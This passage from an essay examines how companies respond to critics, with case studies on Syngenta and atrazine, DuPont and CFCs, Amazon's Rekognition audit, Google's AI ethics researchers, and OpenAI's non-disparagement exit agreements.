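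The evidence about what Syngenta did next is much better than the evidence about lead, because many of the company's internal documents became public after water suppliers sued it over the cost of filtering out atrazine. Syngenta settled the case in 2012. Howard (2013), who worked from the unsealed files, reported that the company had commissioned a psychological profile of Hayes, looked into the personal life of a judge and hired a detective agency to investigate scientists on a federal advisory panel. Syngenta also kept a list of 130 people and groups that it could recruit as apparently independent experts.

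Sherry Ford, Syngenta's communications manager, recorded plans to undermine Hayes in her notes from 2004 and 2005. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Syngenta Harassed the Scientist Who Exposed Risks of its Herbicide Atrazine* reports that one idea was the "publication of 3rd party critique of his science". Others were to investigate his funding and his wife, according to Rachel Aviv's 2014 article in *The New Yorker*. A critique by outsiders could have been a fair rebuttal, at least if they had disclosed who paid them, but investigating his wife had no bearing on his research on frogs.

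These notes are evidence of intent, but they do not show that Syngenta carried out every idea. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Interference in the Science of Atrazine (Again)* acknowledges that it isn't clear what the company did with the detectives' findings about the panel. Truthout's *Syngenta's Paid Third Party Pundits Spin the News on Atrazine* reports that Steven Milloy, a commentator who helped to target Hayes, received an unknown number of $25,000 cheques from Syngenta to amplify its message on atrazine. The payments are well documented, but an instruction to target Hayes in particular is not.

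The company had other concerns besides Hayes. Global Energy Monitor's index of the unsealed documents lists a dossier on a *Huffington Post* reporter. It also lists an August and September 2009 request for public relations help, made when newspapers and an environmental group were documenting spikes of atrazine in drinking water. The timing of the request fits the prediction that attacks increase when criticism is close to having an effect.

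Syngenta also had a scientific case. At a meeting in 2001, its statistical consultant concluded that Hayes's results were not statistically significant. David Wake later called the consultant's points "routine and ridiculous", but he was a professor in Hayes's department and not a neutral judge. Experiments that Syngenta paid for and the EPA required were a more serious challenge. Two laboratories raised the same species of frog in atrazine at concentrations from 0.01 to 100 parts per billion and found no effect on the sex organs. In 2007 the EPA concluded that atrazine did not harm the sexual development of amphibians and that no further tests were needed.

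Hayes replied with a larger claim in 2010, when he and his colleagues reported that four of 40 genetically male frogs raised in 2.5 parts per billion of atrazine had turned into females that could lay eggs. That year the biologists Jason Rohr and Krista McCoy reviewed the wider research on fish and amphibians. They found changes in the form of the sex organs in seven of ten studies, which broadly supports Hayes. But only one of six studies showed an increase in aromatase, the enzyme he thought was turning males into females. The case that atrazine affects frogs therefore looks stronger than his explanation of how it does so, and both sides had some basis for their positions.

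Syngenta's plans would count as discrediting Hayes even if all his findings about frogs were wrong. He also gave the company material to use against him by sending its employees taunting and sometimes obscene emails for years. Syngenta published them in 2010 when it complained to his university. The emails were genuine and showed something of his temper, but they gave the public no information about atrazine. Syngenta both pointed out checkable mistakes and attacked Hayes personally, which is evidence against the prediction that a firm will do only the first.

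### DuPont and the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, cooled refrigerators and propelled aerosol sprays for decades. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, of the University of California, Irvine, proposed that CFCs drift to the stratosphere and release chlorine there. Chlorine breaks down ozone, the gas that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light, and a single atom can destroy a great many ozone molecules because the reaction does not use it up. DuPont, the world's largest CFC maker, had more than half of US production capacity.

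DuPont at first helped to fund academic research and urged Congress to wait two or three years for the results, according to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997). It also warned that CFCs supported more than 200,000 American jobs, and promised to stop making them if credible research showed a significant threat to health. Consumers did not wait for the research, and Johnson Wax gave up CFCs in its aerosols in 1975. Other brands followed, and in 1978 the US government banned non-essential uses. This left American producers with more factories than they needed and unable to raise their prices.

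In 1980 the EPA proposed further limits on CFCs, and DuPont helped to set up an industry alliance to resist them. Over the next few years, new estimates helped DuPont's case by lowering the predicted eventual loss of ozone from 10 to 15 per cent to between 2 and 4 per cent. Then, in 1985, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. DuPont's own scientists ran the models again in 1986, this time assuming that production would grow, and found that ozone would fall significantly in almost every scenario. That September the company announced its support for limits. A year later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, agreeing to halve production by 2000, and in March 1988 DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

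DuPont's spending on the search for substitutes is a useful check on its statements. The figures come from Smith (1998), who studied the ethics of the company's strategy.

| Period | DuPont's public position | Spending on substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-1970s | The science is too weak to justify wide regulation | $3–4 million a year |
| Early 1980s | Opposes further controls | Nothing |
| After the discovery of the ozone hole | Supports international limits from 1986 | $5 million |
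| 1988 to 1993 | Will phase out CFCs | More than $500 million in total by 1993 |

The large sums came only after the treaty had guaranteed a market. DuPont expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much as the two main CFCs, and no customer would pay that while CFCs were available. At five times the price, DuPont could lose four-fifths of its volume and still take in the same revenue. The substitutes were also hard to make, so few competitors could produce them.

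DuPont gave a different explanation. One of its managers told Congress that nobody discussed the financial effect in the week it decided to abandon CFCs. That may be true, but Maxwell and Briscoe point out that the company had turned towards substitutes two years earlier. New evidence clearly affected the timing of the decision. *DU PONT*, a Greenpeace critique, cites a letter of 4 March 1988 in which the chairman, Richard Heckert, told senators that the company stood by its old pledge to stop making CFCs if the evidence required it. At that point DuPont still regarded severe cuts as unwarranted. Later that month, a scientific panel that included a DuPont scientist reported that ozone over the northern hemisphere had already fallen by 1.7 to 3 per cent. DuPont announced the phase-out within a week.

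Profit alone cannot explain the timing either. CFCs had earned poor margins since the late 1970s, and DuPont had identified possible substitutes by then. But in 1986 strict American rules began to look inevitable. A treaty would also bind DuPont's European rivals and create customers for the expensive alternatives. Smith dates the expiry of DuPont's patents to the 1940s, which contradicts some observers' suggestion that the company switched because they were running out. The best reading is that the ozone hole and the threat of regulation forced a decision, and the prospect of profitable substitutes made it much easier for DuPont to accept limits. This fits DuPont's later opposition to restrictions on HCFCs, substitutes that also harmed the ozone layer, though less.

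The CFC industry attacked its critics, mostly early on. *The Skeptics vs. the Ozone Hole* reports that in 1975 CFC companies hired the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton, which organised a month-long American speaking tour for Richard Scorer, a British scientist who called Molina and Rowland "doomsayers". In 1977 the president of an aerosol company suggested that the KGB was orchestrating the criticism of CFCs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ozone Warning* (1988). The Vindicator's 2006 column *There's science and there's nonsense* describes milder treatment, with Rowland facing little more than an attack from a trade magazine and some pickets in Stockholm. None of these accounts attributes a personal attack to DuPont.

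The attacks came while Congress and a dozen states were considering bills against CFCs, as the economic argument predicts. Once DuPont expected to gain from a treaty, it had little reason to discredit the scientists whose findings supported one, and by 1991 its executives were using new ozone data to urge the EPA to move faster. The model of manufactured doubt fits less well, because it predicts that an industry will give up the argument only when scientists are nearly certain. DuPont changed sides in 1986, while scientists still disagreed about what had caused the ozone hole.

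DuPont changed sides and Syngenta did not, although DuPont's business seems to have been the larger one. Its CFC sales were about $600 million a year, or 2 per cent of the company's total, while Aviv put American sales of atrazine at about $300 million. The figures come from different decades, and one covers a company while the other covers a national market. But DuPont had a substitute to sell, and could expect a treaty to make customers buy it.

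### Counts from the reviews

Three recent reviews collect cases like these, and they appear to disagree about how common attacks on critics are. *The science of spin* (Goldberg and Vandenberg, 2021) examined the tobacco, coal and sugar industries, Syngenta, and the Marshall Institute, a think tank that disputed climate science. It identified 28 tactics for manufacturing doubt. It found that all five attacked the design of unwelcome studies, but it found attacks on opponents' personal or professional reputations in only two. *The Science for Profit Model* (Legg, Hatchard and Gilmore, 2021) drew on 68 publications about eight sectors, from gambling to pharmaceuticals. It found companies monitoring or attacking scientists and scientific organisations in every sector except mining and other extractive industries.

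Much of the difference comes from the definitions. Legg and colleagues count surveillance as well as attacks, and they include a whole sector if one company in it did either. They give the example of a researcher on childhood lead exposure whom the industry called an "over-emotional, untrustworthy anti-lead fanatic". Neither count can be used as a rate. Goldberg and Vandenberg chose five cases that were already well documented. Even if they had drawn the cases at random, two out of five would be compatible with a true figure anywhere between about 5 and 85 per cent.

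Goldberg and Vandenberg also claim that the tactics all five organisations used were the most effective. Their counts cannot support this, because companies may all copy a tactic that does not work. They are more careful about intent, noting that people with honest motives also exaggerate or hold one-sided conferences.

*Intimidation against advocates and researchers in the tobacco, alcohol and ultra-processed food* (Evans-Reeves, Matthes and colleagues, 2024) is the newest of the three and deals directly with the treatment of critics. It covers 64 sources published between 2000 and 2021, of which 40 concern tobacco, 25 processed food and soft drinks, and six alcohol, with some overlap. Public discrediting appears in 32 of the sources, legal threats or lawsuits in 14, surveillance in ten, and freedom of information requests in eight. Opponents called researchers extremists, zealots and "food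 fascists", said they lacked the necessary skills, or accused them of being motivated by money.

Companies usually left public discrediting to others. Of the 32 sources that covered it, 23 attributed it to people or groups with industry links, such as front groups, lobbyists and paid consultants, while nine attributed it to companies acting in their own name. In New Zealand, researchers sued a consultant for defamation, and he admitted that industry had paid for his attacks on them and that the attacks were untrue. The evidence of industry involvement is much weaker for the most serious incidents. Six sources describe violence or threats of violence, including a raid on the home of a Nigerian tobacco campaigner in which gunmen killed two people, but nobody has established a link between any of these incidents and a company.

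Evans-Reeves and colleagues also found only two sources that mention people leaving their jobs over intimidation, though someone who has left the field is unlikely to write an article about it. They warn against taking comfort from the low number, since campaigners in separate interviews described being driven out of tobacco control altogether.

### The industries nobody has counted

All three reviews start from publications about misconduct. Evans-Reeves and colleagues included only articles that reported at least one instance of intimidation. Legg and colleagues included only literature on how industries influence science, and more than a third of it was recommended by experts they had consulted. An industry that left scientists alone when they reported bad news could not appear in the Evans-Reeves review and was unlikely to appear in the Legg review.

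A made-up example shows how misleading the published cases can be. Suppose 200 industries each face a scientist with damaging evidence. Half of all attacks on these scientists reach the literature, but only one in a hundred of the industries that do not attack is ever studied, because there is so little to write about. If 20 industries attack, a reviewer will find ten that did and about two that did not, and will report attacks in 83 per cent of cases. If 120 attack, the reviewer will find 60 that did and about one that did not, and will report 98 per cent. The reported rates are both high, although the true rates are 10 and 60 per cent.

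Litigation makes the problem worse. Tobacco dominates these reviews partly because lawsuits in the 1990s opened the industry's files, including a Philip Morris plan to weaken the credibility of anti-smoking organisations and their leaders. Litigation also revealed Syngenta's plans. Courts open files when someone has suffered enough harm to sue and has enough money to persist, so the known cases come disproportionately from industries whose critics were at least partly right. Companies that attacked a mistaken scientist may be almost entirely missing from the literature.

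The bias also runs in the other direction, since some attacks never come to light. *Scientists targeted by dark PR tactics* (2025) describes anonymous smear articles and copyright claims against scientists who criticised projects to revive extinct species. It cites an academic expert on public relations who said that companies may have no direct part in such campaigns, and that investors, lobby groups or outside agencies sometimes act on their own. Syngenta's plans also stayed hidden for years. Ford's notes were about seven years old when the atrazine suit ended, and until then Hayes's complaints about the company could easily have sounded paranoid.

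So "predictably" can only mean something fairly modest here. The reviews give a good idea of how a company will act if it does try to discredit a critic. It will probably use outsiders to question the critic's competence, motives and funding. This does not help much in tracing a particular insult to a company, because unpaid people also call their opponents zealots.

DuPont's history supports a more useful prediction, that how a company treats its critics depends on what it expects to gain or lose from the rule they want. Comparing DuPont at different times avoids part of the selection problem, because the firm and the product stay the same. But DuPont is only one company, and scholars studied it because it changed sides.

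No one can yet quantify Needleman's "almost certainly". Researchers would need a list of products chosen without regard to how their makers behaved, such as every pesticide the EPA reviewed in a particular decade. They would then have to identify each product's leading scientific critic and search equally hard for attacks on every critic. Even this count would be a minimum, because most of the companies' files would still be closed.

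## Amazon and Google against researchers who criticised their systems, 2019–2021

In 2018 and 2019 researchers made much the same complaint about five companies that sold software for analysing faces, and the companies responded in very different ways, Amazon most combatively. This allows a small comparison of a kind that the reviews of older industries lack. Google's dispute with Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell is harder to interpret because they were its employees.

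### The audit of Rekognition

Joy Buolamwini, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and Gebru published the first study, *Gender Shades*, in February 2018. They tested products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii that classified faces as male or female. Some widely used collections of test photographs contained as few as 5 per cent darker-skinned people, so they assembled their own from pictures of members of parliament. About 45 per cent of the people in the new collection were women and 46 per cent had darker skin. Buolamwini and Gebru sent their findings to the three companies in December 2017, seven weeks before they became public.

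For *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added Amazon and the smaller firm Kairos. They submitted each photograph as an ordinary software developer would, took the label the product rated more likely, and counted the mistakes, leaving out faces the product failed to detect. Amazon's product, Rekognition, got 8.66 per cent of all faces wrong. It misclassified 31.37 per cent of darker-skinned women and none of the lighter-skinned men.

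The table gives the gap between each product's error rates for its worst and best groups, in percentage points.

| Company | May 2017 | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Megvii | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5 |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4 |

All three companies in the first study released new versions within seven months, and IBM did so after 66 days. Public embarrassment may well have made them improve, but nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so their products might have been improving without it. Amazon's overall error rate in 2018 was already lower than IBM's had been a year earlier.

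### Amazon's objections to the method

Amazon replied the day after the results became public. In the company's post, *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*, Matt Wood, who ran artificial intelligence at its cloud computing division, Amazon Web Services, called the research misleading and its conclusions false. Most of the post concerned the researchers' method.

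Wood's main objection was that the audit had tested facial analysis, not facial recognition. Facial analysis guesses general features such as gender or a smile, while facial recognition matches a face to a particular person, which is what police use it for. Wood argued that the two rely on different technology and data, so errors in one can't measure the accuracy of the other. *Note to Press* (2019), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, made the same objection and called the allegations against Amazon "more fiction than fact".

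The distinction is real, and a 31 per cent error rate in guessing gender does not mean that police would misidentify 31 per cent of darker-skinned women. Buolamwini answered that the two technologies are closely related and that any system that analyses faces needs checking for bias. She also pointed out that police can use gender to narrow a search, according to Biometric Update's *Buolamwini responds to Amazon as police admit facial recognition recommendations not followed*. Later in 2019 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government body, published tests of 189 recognition algorithms. In tests of whether two photographs showed the same person, false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African-American faces than for white ones, depending on the algorithm. The results support Buolamwini's concern about the technology in general but do not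 give an error rate for Rekognition.

Wood also objected that the researchers had not said what confidence threshold they used. Rekognition gives each answer a confidence score, and customers can ignore answers that score below a threshold they choose. The choice of threshold can greatly change the results. When IBM tested its own product on a replica of the first audit, it counted only answers with a score above 99 per cent and reported an error rate of 3.46 per cent for darker-skinned women, whereas Raji and Buolamwini found 16.97 per cent.

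But a high threshold can also hide poor performance by withholding answers. Suppose a product classifies 100 women and gets 31 wrong. If a threshold removes 28 of the wrong answers and 19 of the right ones, 53 answers remain and three of them are wrong. The reported error rate falls to about 6 per cent, but nearly half the women get no answer. A fair comparison needs both the error rate and the share of people left without an answer for every group.

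Amazon recommended a 99 per cent confidence threshold to police, so its objection also depended on whether police followed the advice. In *Defense of Amazon's face recognition tool undermined by its only known police client*, Menegus reported that the Washington County Sheriff's Office in Oregon was the only law enforcement agency Amazon had acknowledged as a customer. A spokesperson for the office told him, "We do not set nor do we utilize a confidence threshold." The office later explained that it used Rekognition only for leads and that officers made the decisions, which is a meaningful safeguard but a different one from the threshold Amazon's objection relied on.

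Wood's point about the software version was correct. Raji and Buolamwini ran their test in August 2018, and Amazon updated Rekognition that November, two months before they published. Buolamwini replied that customers sometimes keep using older versions, and asked how many had switched. An audit of a product that changes every few months will nearly always be slightly out of date, and the 31 per cent figure measures Rekognition as it was in August 2018.

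Amazon ran its own test of the newer version on more than 12,000 photographs, with 1,000 men and 1,000 women from each of six ethnic groups, and found no significant difference in how accurately it guessed gender. With 1,000 women in each group, the test would have revealed an error rate near 31 per cent, so the two results must differ because of the version, the threshold or the photographs. Outsiders could not tell which because, as Buolamwini complained, Amazon gave too little information about its photographs. In a second test, of recognition, Amazon searched a million images for politicians' faces and found no false matches at the 99 per cent threshold. It did not report how often Rekognition missed a true match, which usually happens more often at such a high threshold.

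### Amazon's complaints about the researchers

Amazon also criticised the researchers' conduct. Wood put the word "tests" in quotation marks and accused the researchers of amplifying false conclusions through the news media. He also wrote that they had neither acknowledged nor accepted Amazon's offers to discuss and collaborate on the results. In February 2019 Michael Punke, the AWS vice-president for global public policy, claimed in AWS's *Some Thoughts on Facial Recognition Legislation* that outside groups had used Rekognition improperly in every test and had "refused to make their training data and testing parameters publicly available".

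Punke was answering several critics, including the ACLU, an American civil liberties group. In 2018 the ACLU had used Rekognition to compare photographs of every member of Congress with 25,000 arrest photographs, and the system wrongly matched some of the politicians to people who had been arrested. The ACLU had used Amazon's own default settings, so "improperly" was a strange word for its test, although Amazon recommended stricter settings to police.

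His complaint about Raji and Buolamwini's secrecy is partly fair and partly confused. They were testing finished products, so they had no training data to withhold. They did withhold their test photographs between the two audits. This was reasonable, since a company that had the photographs could tune its product to them, but it also stopped Amazon from rerunning the exact test. The original study did describe how to build an equivalent set.

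These remarks could have lowered readers' trust in Raji and Buolamwini by suggesting that they were careless, uncooperative and keen on publicity. Still, the remarks were mild compared with Syngenta's plans for Tyrone Hayes. Neither post named the researchers or discussed their funding, private lives or motives for studying bias.

### The letter from other researchers

In spring 2019 a group of AI researchers published a letter defending the audit and asking Amazon to stop selling Rekognition to police. Metz and Singer's *AI experts question Amazon’s facial-recognition technology* counted at least 25 signatories when the letter was released, and Computerworld's *Google, Facebook, Microsoft AI experts slam Amazon’s Rekognition* later reported around 45. The signatories included Yoshua Bengio, who had just won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and Anima Anandkumar, a former principal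 scientist at Amazon.

The letter's signatories accused Wood and Punke of having "misrepresented the technical details for the work", according to VentureBeat's *Prominent AI researchers call on Amazon to stop selling Rekognition facial analysis*. They disputed Wood's claim that facial analysis and facial recognition have completely different foundations. They wrote that many specialists regard the two as closely related and that developers can use recognition data to train analysis software, so bias in one is a reason to worry about the other.

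The letter made a technical argument, and its signatories were well qualified to make it, but not all of them were disinterested. Some worked for Google, Microsoft and Facebook, which competed with Amazon for AI researchers or customers, and Gebru was defending a line of work she had helped to start. Dismissing Amazon's objections because it sold Rekognition would mean treating the letter with some of the same suspicion, so it makes more sense to judge both on their arguments. Amazon was right that the audit could not give an error rate for police searches, but the audit did give cause for concern about those searches, as the signatories argued.

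### What Amazon stood to lose

Besides the sheriff's office in Oregon, police in Florida had used Rekognition, and Amazon had pitched it to Immigration and Customs Enforcement, the federal agency that deports people. The sums involved may have been small. The ACLU paid $12.33 for its whole test, so a police department could run a great many searches without becoming an important customer. Amazon probably had more to lose from damage to its reputation with other government buyers of cloud services, or from a law restricting facial recognition. This is an inference from Amazon's business, and no document from the dispute confirms it.

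Amazon faced a real threat of legislation. Civil rights groups and some shareholders were already pressing the company to stop selling to police, and San Francisco banned its agencies from using facial recognition in May 2019. In her written testimony to a committee of Congress that month, *Facial Recognition Technology (Part 1)*, Buolamwini (2019) asked for a halt to police adoption until lawmakers had set rules. In his post, Punke had supported a national law and proposed guidelines that included human review and public reporting by police, but he had opposed bans. Amazon was disputing the evidence and lobbying over the terms of regulation at the same time, whereas the model of manufactured doubt treats these as successive stages.

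Executives signed both posts and published them on a company site, so it was clear who was responsible and there was no hidden payer. Why they wrote as they did is unclear. Amazon had an obvious commercial reason to defend Rekognition, and Punke's job was to influence policy. But Wood's technical objections are also what an engineer would write if he sincerely thought the test was wrong, and IBM had made a similar point about thresholds. ITIF's agreement is weak evidence either way, because ITIF published within days of Wood's post and could have reached the same view independently, taken it from his post or heard it from Amazon.

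IBM is the most useful comparison because it also sold facial recognition to governments, and Buolamwini had criticised it a year earlier for a bigger accuracy gap than Amazon's. Insurance Journal's *MIT Researcher Exposing Bias in Facial Recognition Tech Triggers Amazon’s Wrath* (2019) reported that IBM released a new version and later described "a very fruitful relationship" with her. Her research could have hurt both companies commercially, so commercial interest alone can't explain why only Amazon fought her in public. One possible reason is that Amazon was under more pressure over its sales to police. Another is that IBM had learned of the findings privately and had time to prepare a fix.

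To make its software more accurate, IBM built a collection of a million faces from photographs posted on Flickr by people who had not agreed to this use.

In June 2020, during protests over racial injustice across the United States, Amazon announced that it would stop selling facial recognition to police for at least a year. IBM left the market, and Microsoft said it would not sell to police until Congress passed a law. Amazon's announcement came seventeen months after the audit. The research had given campaigners and legislators evidence to cite, but the timing suggests that the protests did more to bring about the pause.

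### Google and its own researchers

Gebru worked at Google when she signed the letter against Amazon. In 2020 she and Mitchell, a colleague at Google Research, joined Raji, Buolamwini and two others in a paper on the ethics of auditing facial software. They warned that well-meant audits could harm the people they were supposed to protect (Raji, Gebru and colleagues, 2020). Google's name appears beside both women's on the paper, so the company let its staff publish at least some criticism of commercial AI. Work that reflected badly on Google's own business was harder for it to tolerate.

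The conflict was over a paper on the risks of large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots. Google was developing such models too. Gebru left in December 2020. Google treated her departure as a resignation, while Gebru said the company had fired her. Google dismissed Mitchell in February 2021.

Whether Gebru resigned or was dismissed matters for judging how fairly Google treated her, but it doesn't settle the company's motive. An employer may gladly accept the resignation of a critic it wants to be rid of, or dismiss a critic for reasons unrelated to her research.

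Google had a commercial interest in language models, and as the employer it had power over both researchers. This documented link is closer than the one most outside critics have with the companies they criticise. Showing that the commercial interest influenced the decisions would require evidence of what the managers involved wrote at the time. If they objected to the paper's scholarship, they would have pointed to particular errors or missing research, and would have held flattering papers to the same standard. If lawyers were worried about liability, they would have objected to particular sentences, whoever had written them. A workplace conflict would probably have left traces from before the paper existed. The best evidence of a commercial motive would be messages about the harm the paper might do to products or sales. Several of these explanations could be true together, since a manager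 who already finds an employee difficult may be quicker to see faults in her work.

Google's reported review of papers on "sensitive topics" applied to subjects rather than individuals, so a quarrel with one researcher would not explain it. Either commercial caution or ordinary legal caution could. Comparing the changes reviewers made to papers about Google's products with those they made to papers about other companies' products would help distinguish the two.

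A public claim that a researcher had broken internal rules could discredit her, even if holding back her paper did not. Outsiders would also find that claim harder to check than a claim that her paper was poor.

Online harassment followed the departures. Google's interest in language models is not evidence that the company encouraged the harassment, since a public dispute with a famous employer can draw harassers to a researcher even if no one at the company wants that.

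## OpenAI's exit agreements and the price of speaking

Gebru and Mitchell kept criticising Google after they left, and Google could do little to stop them. Until May 2024, OpenAI had much more power over its former staff. A large part of their pay had come in shares, and OpenAI told them they could lose those shares unless they promised never to criticise the company.

### How the exit papers worked

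At the time, an OpenAI employee earned a salary of about $300,000 and received about $500,000 a year in units, a form of ownership in the company, according to Getahun's *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements*. Units vest, meaning that the employee comes to own them over time. Silicon Valley employees generally assume that a company cannot take back vested shares, just as it cannot take back salary it has already paid.

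Piper (2024), in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*, revealed on 17 May that OpenAI required departing staff to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, which barred them from criticising the company. Even admitting that the agreement existed violated it. Anyone who refused to sign, or signed and later violated the agreement, could lose all their vested units.

Five days later Vox, the news site where Piper worked, published the exit documents. OpenAI sent departing employees a letter requiring them to sign a release of claims within 60 days if they wanted to keep their units. People who sign a release usually give up the right to sue, often in exchange for extra money. OpenAI added the ban on criticism and offered only the units the employee had already earned. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, called the threat to take back vested equity "egregious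 and unusual".

In practice, people often had much less than 60 days. In two cases that Vox reviewed, the agreement expired after seven days. When one employee asked for another two weeks, a company representative warned that not signing could affect their equity and added that OpenAI was "just doing things by the book".

One former employee hired a lawyer and still refused to sign. OpenAI then dropped the threat to cancel his units but told him he could not take part in future tender offers, the occasional events at which a private company lets staff sell their shares. He would still own the units but might have no way to sell them. The founding documents of the company that held the staff's equity gave OpenAI complete discretion over who could sell and let it reduce a dismissed employee's holdings to zero.

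These terms changed an employee's incentives far more than ordinary share ownership does. In the earlier example, an employee with $5 million of shares gained about 50 cents by writing a hostile post about a critic. Under OpenAI's terms, an employee with the same holding could lose the full $5 million by criticising the company once. Even if she thought OpenAI had only a one-in-ten chance of carrying out the threat, her expected loss from speaking would be $500,000. OpenAI spent nothing to obtain her promise of silence, because all it offered in return was to let her keep shares she already owned.

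*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that signers risked more than their shares, since one who later damaged OpenAI's reputation could in principle owe more than they had. No court has tested that reading, but a former employee deciding whether to publish a critical article would have had to consider the possibility.

### What Kokotajlo stood to lose

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI as a governance researcher in 2022 and resigned in 2024, saying he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI). He refused to sign the exit agreement, even though he believed he would lose his units.

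TIME's *Daniel Kokotajlo* puts the value of his OpenAI equity at approximately $2 million. In the comments on *simeon_c's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, Kokotajlo wrote that it was unclear how to value the equity but that it "probably would have been about 85% of my family's net worth at least". If both figures are right, the family had roughly $350,000 in other assets, which is believable for a researcher in his early thirties. The $2 million figure also fits his pay, since two years of units at $500,000 a year come to $1 million and investors' valuation of OpenAI had risen sharply since he joined. It is a reasonable estimate, but nobody could have known the true value until he was able to sell.

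Kokotajlo risked about $2 million by refusing, and at the time he had every reason to think the money was gone, but he appears not to have lost it. A commenter in the same thread wrote that Piper's reporting had pushed OpenAI to give the units back, and OpenAI has maintained since May 2024 that it never cancelled anyone's units.

OpenAI was worth about $80 billion then and $1.25 trillion by November 2026. Kokotajlo's units would now be worth about $31 million if he had kept them all and OpenAI had issued no new shares. New shares will have reduced that figure, perhaps by a lot. Even so, he may grow richer when investors ignore his warnings.

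### What OpenAI said and what it changed

OpenAI first responded that it had never cancelled a current or former employee's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. Piper's sources thought this was a change of policy. When she asked whether it was, a spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

The next day Sam Altman, the chief executive, apologised. He wrote that the provision should never have been in any document, that he had not known about it, and that this was one of the few times he had been "genuinely embarrassed" while running OpenAI. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had noticed it about a month earlier.

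The papers that Vox published make these accounts harder to believe. On 10 April 2023, Altman had signed the founding documents, which included clauses on cancelling units. His signature proves that he approved the terms but not that he read them, since chief executives sign many long documents drafted by lawyers. Kwon's position is weaker, because he had signed the separation letter, which contained the threat in one plain sentence. Company representatives were also repeating the threat to departing employees that spring, so at least some people at OpenAI understood it.

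In a court declaration in April 2025, former OpenAI researcher Todor Markov called Altman "a person of low integrity" and said he had lied to employees about how much he knew, according to Fortune (2025). Altman's honesty matters here because his defence depends on his word. But Markov was by then working for Anthropic, a competitor. The signed papers support his general complaint but don't prove that Altman lied.

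On 22 May, OpenAI announced that it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and release former employees from existing ones, unless both sides had promised not to disparage each other. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the company told former staff the next day that it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed. The article described the release as covering a majority of former staff. Mutual promises are most likely among senior people who negotiated their departures, so the exception may have kept some of those who knew most bound by their agreements. Vox pointed out that OpenAI had not promised to let every former employee sell their units.

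These papers are the strongest grade of evidence that a company used money to prevent criticism. They are weaker evidence of why it did so. According to Kwon, OpenAI adopted the provision in 2019, three years before it released ChatGPT, when the company was worth a small fraction of its later value. A lawyer could have written it simply to give a client maximum protection. The seven-day deadlines and the threat over tender offers came later, when shares were worth far more, but they could equally be the work of staff enforcing the rules they had been given.

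### Anthropic's clauses

Anthropic, which many former OpenAI staff founded or joined over safety concerns, had used similar clauses. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, accused the company of this on the site in the summer of 2024. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied in July that the company had included non-disparagement terms by default in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He conceded that this conflicted with Anthropic's mission and wrote that the company had begun removing the terms in June. He added that people who had signed were free to say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce the clauses against anyone who raised safety concerns.

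An employee who refused Anthropic's terms gave up severance, which is normally money beyond what the employee has already earned, whereas one who refused OpenAI's could lose most of their savings. But a secret promise misleads the public in much the same way at either company, and Anthropic began removing its clauses only after Vox exposed OpenAI's. A company that warns about AI can evidently adopt the same contracts as its rivals, perhaps without much thought.

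### Ordinary reasons for confidentiality

AI companies have good reasons to keep some things secret. A departing researcher may know how to train a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars, where the company's security is weak, or which instructions make a model help with a weapon. Publishing this information could harm the public as well as the company. Colleagues also need to be able to discuss half-formed ideas without having them made public later.

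Kokotajlo refused to sign the exit agreement, but he was bound by the confidentiality obligations he had accepted when he joined OpenAI, and he said in the LessWrong thread that he was still not completely free to speak. The exit agreement would also have banned him from criticizing the company, even when the criticism was based entirely on public information. The reasons for protecting secrets do not explain why a former employee should be barred from giving an opinion of a published safety policy.

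The two are harder to separate in practice. One person in simeon_c's thread had signed OpenAI confidentiality agreements at least three times, for a month's work, an event and a talk, and considered them perfectly reasonable. Another had met many people who were unsure what their agreements covered and so said almost nothing about the organisation. If asking a lawyer is expensive and a mistake could cost millions, people who sign a narrow agreement can end up keeping quiet about much more than the secrets it protects.

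### What the shares are worth now

The sums have grown since Kokotajlo left. OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025, according to projections shared with investors, which the Wall Street Journal first reported and Quartz summarised. That is three times the annual figure reported in 2024. A few very large packages for top researchers will have raised the average, so a typical employee probably received less.

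Founders' holdings vary much more. Fortune (2026) reported in February that Altman owns no OpenAI shares. Forbes estimated in 2025 that each of Anthropic's seven co-founders was worth about $1.2 billion. Investors valued the company at $61.5 billion at the time. At its offer price it was worth about 18 times that, though the founders now own smaller percentages.

Money on this scale does not keep everyone quiet. *‘I’m just stuck’* (Roytburg, 2026) describes Andrew Ho, who left OpenAI in July after eight months. He held about $700,000 in shares, a large part of his net worth, which he could not sell until after OpenAI's listing. The morning after announcing his departure, he wrote a post advising former colleagues to sell if they could, saying that the leading laboratories were overvalued and might plausibly fall by half. A fall of that size would cost him about $350,000. His warning was about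 AI's finances, not its dangers, and his new company sells training data to the same laboratories, so the post could also have impressed or offended his customers. Still, OpenAI's old exit agreement would probably have forbidden the post, and he wrote it while he could not sell his own shares.

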